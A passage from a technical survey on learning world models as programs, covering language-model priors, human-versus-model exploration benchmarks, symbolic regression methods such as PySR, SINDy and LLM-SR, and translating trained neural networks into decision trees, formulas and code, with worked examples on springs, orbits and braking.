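When a language model writes the program, the prior comes from its training data. If eight of its ten proposals have a station that works only once, the effect is much like a prior of 80% for that rule. Nobody has to design a language or collect related tasks, and the model can draw on nearly everything people have written about games. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses such a prior to learn programs for partly hidden worlds from a few demonstrations. Its system, Pinductor, never saw the hidden states but performed about as well as a language-model system that did.

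This prior is much harder to inspect than the others. Anyone can look up what VGDL allows or read DreamCoder's library. With a language model, the finished program is readable, but the reasons it was chosen over other programs are in the model's weights. A reader of the refuelling program sees the variable `used` but nothing about energy levels or directions of travel. One partial remedy is to have the language model propose many rules, then use an explicit prior and likelihood to rank them. PoE-World does something similar when it fits weights to its rules.

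### People and models in unfamiliar worlds

If people have better priors or use evidence better, they should learn unfamiliar worlds faster than AI systems. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds, 17 of them with random events. The player first explores a world without any goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. The player then takes one of three tests: filling in a hidden part of a later frame, noticing when a rule changes, or reaching a given arrangement of the grid. Players know the type of test in advance, but not its details.

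The human score was 90.2%, based on 517 people. OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5%, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%. The comparison favors people, because the human score on each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. But many of the planning tests were easy. An agent acting at random reached the goal within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time, so Opus 4.6's 55.8% on these tests is less impressive than it looks. It scored only 19.8% on noticing changed rules.

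People seem to have explored better. They reset every world at least once, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would to isolate the effect of a single change. They triggered 92.5% of the worlds' rules while exploring, compared with 69% to 83% for the models. If the missing observation is the one that separates two candidate rules, no prior can make up for it. The models also sometimes noticed that the test contradicted a rule they had learned, but relied on the rule anyway.

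Warrier and colleagues also tested an agent that had each world's true program, and it scored well below people on all three tests. The agent used crude methods. It looked for a changed rule by comparing simulations under random actions, and it searched for plans only ten steps deep. As with Schema, a correct program was not enough without a good way of using it.

These models are several versions old, and people may well have lost their lead. On ARC-AGI-3, agents with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed fewer actions than the typical person. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap even with open-weight models, using 12 VGDL games that 32 people had played in a brain scanner. People solved 75% of the levels, DeepSeek V3.2 65%, EMPA 64% and Double DQN 28%. The conditions weren't identical, since people had one minute per level and the models had a limited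 number of steps.

Botos and colleagues also compared how many steps each player needed to win a level for the first time. They measured each player's distance from the human distribution, where zero is a perfect match. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 0.28, EMPA 0.49 and Double DQN 3.07. The language models had only general hints about grid games, while EMPA had the full rule language. But after a first win, people needed a median of 32 steps to win again and EMPA needed 34, while the language models needed 45 to 88. The smaller language models often repeated their first winning route, including its detours.

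*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) finds a similar habit in newer agents. After a disappointing round, college students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The agents also repeated themselves more, and the best student scored higher than any of them. The agents did better at long action sequences and exact calculations, and in one game they wrote programs to infer the hidden rules and check their predictions.

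### Built-in concepts and slow searches

EMPA learned so quickly partly because people had written the games in VGDL, the language EMPA uses to describe them, so the true program was always among its candidates. Similarly, the handwriting model starts with strokes and the physics model with gravity. A sceptic can fairly say that in all three cases, the designers had already done the hard part.

Tsividis and colleagues reply that people don't start from nothing either. Evolution, childhood and culture give them concepts such as objects, goals and causes, and EMPA models learning from that point on. This is a good answer in psychology, but it helps less when an engineer needs to model something nobody knows how to describe. Tsividis and colleagues also leave open whether EMPA would do as well in worlds that fit its language less closely.

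The DeepSeek results weaken the objection, because those models did about as well as EMPA without using its rule language. But the models' concepts come from human text, and people designed all the games, which contain keys, doors and enemies. So we can't tell from these results whether human concepts suit worlds that people didn't design, or whether short programs favour human concepts in general.

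A system can choose among 3.6 × 10³⁷ programs without scoring each one if the program splits into independent parts. EMPA, for example, considers 14 kinds of effect when two objects touch, so ten pairs of object types have about 290 billion combinations of effects. But contact between the player and a key provides no evidence about what happens when a skull touches a wall, and scoring each pair separately takes only 140 calculations. This works less well for ordinary Python, where one line can affect everything after it.

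The other systems score only a few promising candidates. The handwriting model uses fast image processing to suggest ways of drawing a character, DreamCoder uses its neural network, and newer systems use a language model. Bayes' rule can then rank only the candidates that have been proposed. If none of them includes the player's energy, ranking them can't produce that rule. Keeping several proposals is still much better than keeping one, because an agent can look for an action for which they predict different results, such as stepping left and coming back in the refuelling game.

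### Does matching behaviour reveal a program?

A program may predict what people do even if their minds work differently. Davis and Marcus (2015) make this argument against the physics engine in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*. If the string of a swinging pendulum is cut, a person could predict where the weight lands by simulating its path step by step or by using a formula, and would get the same answer either way. Most of the newer studies record only the answers, so they can't show which method people used.

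Some of people's answers don't fit simulation at all. People are bad at drawing the path of the pendulum's weight, but much better at placing a bucket to catch it. If they were running one accurate simulation, they should do both well. In another experiment, people watched a bouncing ball and said which of two targets it would hit first. When the obstacles left only one possible answer, people gave it much earlier than the simulation model predicted. Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate, but think simulation is a small part of how people reason about physics.

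A common defence is that these models describe which conclusions people reach, not how they reach them. This defence keeps the models but gives up the claim that people have a physics program in their heads. The results of Botos and colleagues support the sceptics, because EMPA and the language models work in completely different ways, yet both came close to human learning times.

Brain recordings haven't settled the matter. Botos and colleagues found that the internal states of language models predicted brain activity about ten times as well as EMPA's rules did. But they recorded those states while the models were reading the current screen, before any reasoning or planning, so the result concerns how the brain represents a scene, not how it learns rules. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes the debate over mental simulation as open. *Invariant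 representation of physical stability in the human brain* identifies brain regions that respond to whether objects are stable, but does not establish whether anything like a physics engine runs there.

Engineers can test an artificial agent more directly than psychologists can test a person. EMPA's planner searches inside its written description of the game, so an engineer can change a rule there and see whether the plan changes. An agent built on a language model is harder to judge, because it can also reason about the game without using the program it has written.

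## Finding equations in measured data

The programs described so far mostly model separate events, such as a push, a touch or a refuelling stop. A swinging weight or a chemical reaction changes smoothly, so its rules are more naturally written as equations. Ordinary regression fits the numbers in a formula already chosen, while symbolic regression also searches for the formula itself, giving priority to short ones.

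Suppose someone pulls a weight on a spring 1 metre out and lets go. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting position, v its velocity (also written x′) and x″ its acceleration. The law that the search should find is

x″ = −4x − 0.2v

The term −4x is the pull of the spring, and −0.2v is the damping, which slowly brings the weight to rest. A camera records the position every 0.1 seconds for 20 seconds, with a typical error of 0.2 millimetres. Three readings in a row, x₁, x₂ and x₃, give a velocity of (x₃ − x₁)/0.2 and an acceleration of (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃)/0.01. The 200 readings contain 66 separate groups of three, which give 66 accelerations for the search to fit.

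An extra term never makes the best fit worse, so a search that looked only at error would keep adding terms. Most methods therefore trade error against length. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, use the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a formula as

n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of measurements, and k counts the numbers, variables and operations in the formula. Lower scores are better. For the spring, the scores would be roughly these:

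| Formula for x″ | Length k | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 1.9 | 47 |
| −4x | 3 | 0.022 | −239 |
| −4x − 0.2v | 7 | 0.0024 | −369 |
| −4x − 0.2v + 0.03x² | 13 | 0.0023 | −346 |

Adding the damping term cuts the error by a factor of nine, which justifies the longer equation. Adding the x² term cuts it by only 4%, by fitting noise. The length penalty works like a prior that favours short programs.

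### Evolving formulas

PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer, finds such formulas by evolution. It stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or numbers at the ends. It starts with many random formulas and repeatedly changes the better ones. A mutation might turn −4x − 0.2v² into −4x − 0.2v by removing the square. A crossover might join −4x from one formula with −0.2v from another. PySR also simplifies formulas and adjusts their numbers to fit the data, so evolution only has to find the right shape. It returns the best formula of each length, like the table above, so the user can see where extra length stops improving the fit.

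### Sparse regression on a library

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016, avoids most of this search. The user writes a library of candidate terms, here x, v, x², xv and v². SINDy assumes that the acceleration is a weighted sum of these terms, so ordinary least squares can find all five weights at once. It then drops every term whose weight is below a threshold, say 0.1, and refits the rest, repeating both steps until no more terms drop out.

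| Term | True weight | First fit | After dropping and refitting | Typical error with a worse camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | −4 | −3.98 | −3.99 | 0.34 |
| v | −0.2 | −0.21 | −0.20 | 0.17 |
| x² | 0 | 0.03 | dropped | 0.6 |
| xv | 0 | −0.02 | dropped | 0.5 |
| v² | 0 | 0.01 | dropped | 0.15 |

The last column shows the results for a camera whose typical error is 4 millimetres instead of 0.2. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies the errors, so each acceleration is now off by about 1 metre per second squared, while the damping never contributes more than 0.4. Least squares averages over the 66 accelerations and still estimates the spring's pull to within about 9%. But the typical error in the damping weight is nearly as large as the weight, and noise alone gives x² a weight of around 0.6. A threshold of 0.1 would drop the real damping term about a quarter of the time and usually keep the false x²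 term. A threshold high enough to remove x² reliably would remove the damping too.

Taking readings ten times as often makes each calculated acceleration a hundred times less accurate, because the formula divides by the square of the interval between readings. The recording still shows the damping, since the swings shrink from 1 metre to about 14 centimetres in 20 seconds, but differentiation loses this information. Fitting a smooth curve to the positions before differentiating therefore helps, as does comparing whole predicted paths with the recording.

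SINDy also depends on the choice of coordinate. Suppose a sensor stands 1 metre to the side of the resting position and measures only its distance r from the weight, so that r² = x² + 1. The spring is the same, but its law becomes

r″ = −4r + 4/r − 0.2r′ + r′²/(r³ − r)

No sum of products of r and r′ equals this law exactly, so SINDy with a library of products would need many terms to approximate it, and the approximation would fail outside the measured range. A reader would probably not recognise a spring in the result. Choosing the variables is therefore as important here as it was for images.

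### Networks that write formulas

Evolutionary search starts from scratch on every problem, whereas a pretrained network does most of its computation once, when it trains on a huge number of made-up formulas. For each formula, the training program picks input values and calculates the outputs, and the network learns to produce the formula from these numbers. It writes the formula as a sequence of symbols, such as "add mul 2 sin x 3" for 2 sin(x) + 3. Some networks also predict the constants, while others need a separate step to fit them.

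Pretrained symbolic regression works much less well when the data come from outside the range of the training examples. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained methods and PySR on 144 known formulas, with 255 data points each. The network NeSymReS recovered 31% of the formulas when the inputs came from its own training range, fewer when they came from a small part of that range, and fewer still when they came from outside it. PySR, which has no training range, recovered slightly more than 45% in all three cases.

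Voigt and colleagues illustrate the problem with the force on an electric charge, F = qE. Given data from its training range, a network called E2E returned 0.998qE. Given data from outside that range, it returned 1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E, which gives nearly the right values near the data but has two false terms. Over the whole test, E2E recovered almost none of the true formulas, even though it predicted values more accurately than the other pretrained networks and stayed accurate near data from outside its training range.

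Before searching for an equation, users can convert their data to the range the model was trained on. Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor*, where they trained a language model on inputs with a fixed scale. Multiplying the inputs by a constant is harmless, but shifting them changes the law's form. If the model is given q − 50 and E − 50 instead of q and E, the single term qE becomes a formula with four terms.

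The newer *SymbolicLM* (Yao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) is also a language model, trained on more than 160,000 equations with descriptions of their physical quantities. After a few rounds of refinement, it found the exact form of 58% of the equations in a benchmark taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. But these are textbook equations, so the model may have memorized them.

### Language models that propose formulas as code

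LLM-SR, a 2024 method, uses what a language model knows about science without extra training. The model reads a description of the problem and writes a formula as a Python function with blank constants:

```python
def acceleration(x, v, p):
    return p[0] * x + p[1] * v + p[2] * x**3
```

A numerical optimiser chooses the values in `p` that fit the data best. LLM-SR then shows the language model some of the best functions so far and prompts it to write better ones. If the fitted value of `p[2]` is near zero, for example, the model can drop the cubic term in its next attempt. LLM-SR keeps several separate populations of functions so that one that scores well early doesn't dominate the search.

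A language model can't tell from a single error score which part of a formula is wrong. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each term separately. A language model proposes about five terms at a time, and least squares fits their weights. The system then sets each weight to zero in turn, measures how much the error on held-out data rises, and keeps the six terms whose removal raises it most. The method resembles SINDy, except that a language model writes the library of candidate terms during the search.

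Language models can also guide older search programs such as PySR. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessSR, which can use language models to choose which variables and operations PySR may try and to suggest starting formulas.

### How often these methods recover the true law

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench*, a benchmark that language models can't solve by recalling textbook equations. They had noticed that on Feynman's equations a model's error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, as if it had remembered the answer. One part of the benchmark, LSR-Transform, has 111 problems made by solving familiar equations for an unusual variable. The other, LSR-Synth, has 128 problems (129 in later versions) made by adding invented but plausible terms to known laws, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴) in a reaction rate, where A is a concentration.

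The benchmark measures how well a formula fits the data and whether it has the same form as the true law, ignoring the constants. In the first tests, the best method recovered the form of 31.5% of the LSR-Transform laws. On LSR-Synth, the best result ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. These tests used small models such as GPT-4o-mini, and their results are now only of historical interest.

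By 2026, methods fitted the data far better but still rarely found the true form of the equation. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared published results with a simple method of their own. It starts with the plain variables and adds up to five terms, one at a time, from a fixed library of 10 to 60. At each step, it tries every term in the library, refits everything and keeps the term that reduces the error most.

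| Method on LSR-Synth | Fits within 1% | Same form as the true law |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist, a language-model agent | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed library, no language model | 77.7% | 19.8% |

All these figures for fit ignore the 5% of test points with the largest errors. By the same measure, HarnessSR reached 65.4%, and the system of Li, Zhang and colleagues reached 96.1%. That system gives a small language model numerical tools that a larger model wrote. Running the tools in a fixed order, without any language model, already gave 95.4%. But the larger model developed the tools on these same benchmark problems, so the scores partly reflect tuning to the benchmark.

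The 19.8% for form is probably a little low, because a language model compared each formula with the true law ten times, and the formula counted only if all ten comparisons found a match. Even so, most formulas that fit within 1% did not have the form of the true law.

The library's success also raises doubts about what LSR-Synth measures. The benchmark's complete equations are new, but most of their parts are familiar, such as powers and exponentials. When Yao, Yin and colleagues added a language model's suggestions to the full library, the share of good fits hardly changed, from 77.7% to 77.3%. The same suggestions raised the share from 27.5% to 58.1% when the library was cut down to powers and products. Scientific knowledge therefore helps when the library lacks a term that appears in the law, but the full library lacks such terms for few of the laws in this benchmark.

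The LSR-Transform benchmark may now be easier to solve. *AutoSR* (2026) reports recovering six out of six laws exactly, although these were a selected subset.

### Real and invented worlds

NewtonBench (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tests agents on altered laws of physics. In one task, gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The benchmark has 324 such tasks in 12 areas of physics, and the agent must choose its own experiments, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains. Each area has three levels of difficulty for the equation, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity for the surrounding system, in every combination, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). An agent can't succeed by reciting Newton's law, but it can start from that law and adjust it. It also knows from the start which variables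 matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, whereas scientists often have to find this out.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models in two ways on 118 problems from current research. In the "real" version, a model received published data and tried to find a formula that fits better than the published ones. In the "parallel" version, the researchers added new structure to a published formula and hid the result in a simulator with realistic noise, on which the model could run a limited number of experiments.

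In the parallel version, GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of the tasks, the highest rate of any model tested, compared with an average of about 12% over all models. Models often found the published part of a law but missed the addition. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all 14 models found the published form but none found the complete hidden law.

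Memory explains much of this pattern. Huang and colleagues first checked which formulas the models could write down without seeing any data. The models recovered the published form 92% of the time for formulas that all of them knew and 61% of the time for formulas that none of them knew. Complete recovery was about 12% to 13% in both groups, so knowing the published form didn't help with the new part. The models ran at medium reasoning effort with at most 30 turns, and stronger models have come out since, so results today would probably be higher.

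In the real version, GPT-6's formulas fitted the data about as well as the best published ones on average. But a good fit was a poor guide to whether a formula made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was more consistent with known science only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. In a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

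### Why true laws are hard to recover

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length. With the four basic operations and a choice of x, v or a constant, there are about 26,000 ways to write a formula with three operations, as in the spring's law. With ten operations there are about 3 quadrillion, though many are rearrangements of one another. Shojaee and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Virgolin and Pissis that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem. Short laws can still be easy to find, because NP-hardness describes only the worst case.

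Going from two variables to 20 expands the search from 3 quadrillion formulas to about 6 × 10²⁴. Saveliev and colleagues rate classical methods as poor when there are far more than 20 variables. Their own system has a language model choose the relevant variables from a larger pool, so it depends on what the model has learned about the subject. No method can find a term for an unmeasured quantity.

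A faster search wouldn't help when several formulas fit the data equally well. For example, a spring might have a pull of −4x and a pendulum a pull of −4 sin(x), where x is the pendulum's angle in radians. Up to x = 0.2, the two pulls differ by less than 1%, so even slight noise in the data hides the difference. Choosing the shorter formula would give −4x, which is wrong for the pendulum. Measuring larger swings would separate the two formulas, because at x = 2 the spring's pull is −8 and the pendulum's is about −3.6.

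In *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "pseudo-equation" for a false formula that fits the data well. When the data are noisy, a false formula that fits the noise can have a smaller error than the true law. On one simulated oscillator, LLM-SR's error was about 1,000 times larger outside the range of the data than inside it. Xiao and colleagues reduce the risk of pseudo-equations by turning known facts, such as that bacteria stop growing in extreme heat, into tests that a formula should pass. Experts approve the facts, and a language model writes the tests as code. The method helps only where people already know something about the answer.

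Even a formula that is correct everywhere may not describe a mechanism. The curve x = e^(−0.1t) cos(2t) fits the spring's recording almost perfectly, but it fails if someone pushes the weight halfway through. The law x″ = −4x − 0.2v still works after the push, so it can serve as a world model, but it doesn't predict what happens if someone doubles the mass. The 4 is the spring's stiffness divided by the mass, and a recording made with one weight isn't enough to determine them separately. Doubling the mass would change the law to x″ = −2x − 0.1v, which an experimenter could discover only by trying another weight.

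Saveliev and colleagues' system found a formula that links DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, to how often the enzyme that copies genes into RNA pauses. The formula showed only a correlation in existing data. The researchers then treated cells in the laboratory and sequenced them, and the results supported the link.

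## Translating a trained neural network into a formula or program

To distill a neural network into symbols, an engineer first trains it to predict as accurately as possible, then fits a formula or program to the trained network. Training works well with hundreds of inputs, whereas searches for formulas slow down badly beyond a few variables. A trained network is also a convenient source of data, because it gives an output for any input, without measurement noise.

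One way to translate the small network that learned the box on its grid is to run it on all 100 combinations of cell and push, then find a program that gives the same answers. This copies the network's input-output behaviour and ignores its weights. Another way is to work out what the 64 units in the middle layer compute and write that down. Copying is enough for the box, because there are only 100 cases. But a network that takes camera images has too many possible inputs to test, so a copy is known to match it only on the inputs somebody tried. A translation of the network's inner parts could, in principle, hold for every possible image.

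### Copying behaviour into a decision tree

VIPER, the method in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), copies a trained network's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the ball more than three cells to the left?" that ends in an action. VIPER fits a first tree to recordings of the network's choices. It then lets the tree play and looks up which action the network would have chosen in each situation the tree reaches. It adds these to the data, fits a new tree, and repeats, keeping the best tree at the end. The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations the network would have avoided, so the first recordings don't include them.

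Some mistakes cost much more than others. VIPER therefore samples each situation *s* according to a weight, which *MAVIPER* (2022) gives as

V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

Here V(*s*) is the network's estimate of the total future reward from *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is its estimate after a particular action *a*. The weight is the estimated reward lost by taking the worst available action, or V(*s*) minus the lowest Q(*s*, *a*). Suppose a robot walks down a corridor and then along a cliff, and V is 10 in both places. If the lowest Q is 9.9 in the corridor and −90 at the cliff, the weights are 0.1 and 100. The cliff counts a thousand times as much, so training puts more of the tree's questions there.

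The result can still be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can't follow a deep VIPER tree, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are smaller than those of an earlier method that ignores the cost of mistakes, but don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. A tree copied from a policy also makes no predictions, so it may show that a robot turns left at a cliff but not what would happen if it turned right.

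### Fitting formulas to the inner parts

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) instead translated a network's inner parts. It used a graph network, which treats each particle as a point and each pair of particles as a connection. One small network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair. A second small network takes the sum of the messages that reach a particle and predicts its acceleration. Physics has the same structure, since the sum of the forces on a particle determines its acceleration, but nothing requires the messages to be forces.

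Cranmer and colleagues made this more likely by restricting the messages. An ordinary message had 100 numbers. In one version they cut it to two numbers for a flat world, or three for a world with depth, the same as a force has. In another they kept all 100 but penalised large values, which pushes most of them towards zero. They then measured how well the true forces accounted for the main message components, on a scale from 0 to 1:

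| Simulated world | 100 numbers, no penalty | Two numbers | 100 numbers, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, flat | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gravity, flat | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Electric charges, flat | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

In the spring world, the unrestricted network predicted new data almost as accurately as the one with the penalty (its error was 0.047, compared with 0.045), so its accuracy didn't reveal that its messages were unreadable. The penalty doesn't always work, as the charges show.

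A search for formulas could then work on the messages alone. For the springs it found, after tidying,

message ≈ (0.60Δ*x* + 1.36Δ*y*) × (1 − 1/*r*)

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the distances between two particles in each direction and *r* is the total distance. The message is zero at *r* = 1, which is the resting length of the springs. Searching part by part also saves a great deal of work, as it does for EMPA's rules about pairs of objects.

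Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem whose formula nobody knew, predicting how dense a clump of dark matter is from the clumps around it. Their extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists had designed by hand. They then repeated the work without the densest fifth of the clumps. The network had a lower error than the formula on the training data (0.063 against 0.081), but a higher error on the excluded clumps (0.142 against 0.089).

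Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) moved from simulations to the real solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network wasn't given their masses. It learned one number per body and divided the total force on the body by that number to get the acceleration. A search for a formula that fit the network's force function then returned Newton's law of gravity.

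However, Lemos and colleagues had already built much of Newton's mechanics into the network. It divided force by mass to get acceleration, which is his second law, and they also built in his third law, that two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces. They still had to find how the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a review, still uses the solar system as its example of a law derived from a network's messages.

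The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula leaves out the network's mistakes, which makes it a better world model than the network but an imperfect description of it.

### From a small network to Python

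A formula has no loops or memory, so it can't describe a network that processes a list step by step. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, which turns small recurrent networks into Python. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next.

For the task of adding two binary numbers, MIPS first looks for the smallest network that makes no mistakes. It records the hidden states over many examples and finds that they form four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling them and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. The network is now a lookup table from old bits and inputs to new bits, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. A more compact version of the result, which keeps MIPS's names `a` and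 `b` for the two bits, looks like this:

```python
def add(first, second):
    a, b, total = 0, 0, []
    for p, q in zip(first, second):
        a, b = b ^ p ^ q, b + p + q > 1
        total.append(a)
    return total
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program adds digit by digit, and `b` is the carried digit. A reader has to recognise this, because MIPS cannot give variables meaningful names such as `carry`. Michaud and colleagues then used a formal verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those they never tested.

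MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. It failed on the task of finding the more common of two digits because the network kept a running quantity that didn't fall into clusters. In other tasks, noise put a few wrong entries into the lookup table, so no short formula fitted the table.

Even an exact translation can be unreadable. A direct translation of a network that sums the last five numbers gave a program with five variables, some starting at values like 198 and 483, and update rules such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. Before translating, MIPS can rewrite the hidden state in different coordinates without changing the network's outputs. The resulting program stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

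### Translating transformers

Recurrent networks of this size are now mainly of historical interest, since most large models are transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a language whose operations match a transformer's parts. One operation selects earlier positions in a string, another averages a variable over those positions, and a third transforms the value at each position separately.

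The method first rewrites the whole network as a program with the same outputs, provided that one normalisation step can be simplified without harm. This program is too long to read, with 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string. The method then deletes parts that hardly affect the output and replaces tables of numbers with simple operations such as "select the previous position". In this example, that leaves three lines, which calculate each letter's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction.

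Huang and colleagues trained the networks on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Translation worked only for networks that could also handle the longer strings:

| Type of task | Handled longer strings | Of these, translated | Failed on longer strings | Of these, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Artificial languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

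A network that works on strings of any length has probably learned a general rule, while one that fails on longer strings may rely on many special cases. A failed translation is therefore some evidence that there is no short program to find, but the five languages for which translation failed show that it isn't proof.

Some of the programs are also incomplete. The one for sorting still has a line that calls a small neural network, which Huang and colleagues interpreted from its outputs for twelve sample inputs. They think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a short program, though it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

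### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Lemos and colleagues found Newton's law in a network built to accommodate such a law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network without that design, a transformer with 109 million parameters. They trained it only on the planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

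Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, and ran PySR on its predictions for five separate samples of solar systems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. PySR returned a different formula for every sample, one of them cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, and PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

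PySR returns a formula for any table of numbers, so its output is not evidence that the network follows that formula. Repeating the search on fresh samples is an easy check, and in this case it showed that the formulas were worthless.

The network may still have learned something general about orbits. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so every orbit in their data was an ellipse, and a network can continue an ellipse without computing a force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen when they trained their own transformers on simulated orbits. They checked which quantities they could read off from the internal states with a simple linear formula. When a network was given only the last two positions, they could read off the force almost exactly. With the last 100 positions, they could read off the size and shape of the ellipse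 almost exactly, but the force less well. The network given 100 positions also predicted more accurately.

Liu and colleagues blame the original failure partly on how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols represented neighbouring values, and it learned this only roughly.

A faithful translation of the network with the longer view might therefore be a formula for ellipses. It would be short and readable, but it would fail as soon as a spacecraft fired its engine, just as the curve fitted to the spring's recording fails after a push. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The networks often reconstructed the board wrongly, but in ways that left the same moves legal. A network can perform its training task without storing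 distinctions that don't affect that task, and a translation can't recover distinctions the network didn't store.

### What 99% agreement leaves out

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a program gives the same output as the network it was translated from. Huang and colleagues accept a translation at 90% fidelity, so the program may differ from the network on up to one string in ten. A string is a match only if the program agrees with the network at every position that counts. If 20 positions count and mismatches are independent, 90% fidelity requires about 99.5% agreement at each one.

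Suppose a car has a neural world model that predicts whether the car will stop before it hits an obstacle. An engineer extracts this program from it, with speed in metres per second and the gap in metres:

```python
def stops_in_time(speed, gap):
    return speed**2 / 16 < gap
```

This is the textbook rule for good brakes on a dry road. The engineer compares it with the network on 10,000 recorded situations:

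| Road | Situations | Same prediction | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100% |
| Icy | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

At 15 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres, the program predicts that the car will stop after 14 metres. On ice, with an eighth of the grip, the car needs about 113 metres. The network, which also receives the outside temperature, correctly predicts a crash. If the engineer had collected the data in summer, the program would have matched the network in every case, giving a fidelity of 100%.

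A planner makes the missing 1% much more important. Suppose it compares 100 plans, and each has an independent 1% chance of crossing ice at a speed the program wrongly classifies as safe. The chance that at least one plan does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Such a plan will often rank highest, because it saves the time a careful driver would spend slowing down. VIPER's weights partly address this problem by making serious mistakes count for more, but only in situations that appear in the data.

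Translating the network's inner parts may not help either. Huang and colleagues' method deletes parts that have little effect on its sample of inputs. If one part of the car's network detects ice and changes 1% of the predictions, the method could delete it and still pass the 90% threshold.

### Using the program or the network

The engineer now has to decide whether the program or the network will drive the car. If the program drives, people can read exactly what the car relies on, but the car will crash on ice. If the network drives, the car will brake correctly on ice, but people can no longer rely on the program to predict what the car will do.

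Fidelity doesn't measure whether the network or the program is right when they disagree. In the example above, the network is right and only the reader is wrong. But suppose the network wrongly predicts a safe stop whenever the sun is low, which is the case in 1% of situations. A program with 99% fidelity could leave this flaw out. Someone who read the program would find sensible braking physics and no mention of the sun, and might approve a dangerous network as a result. Using the program instead of the network would have been safer, because the program doesn't have the flaw.

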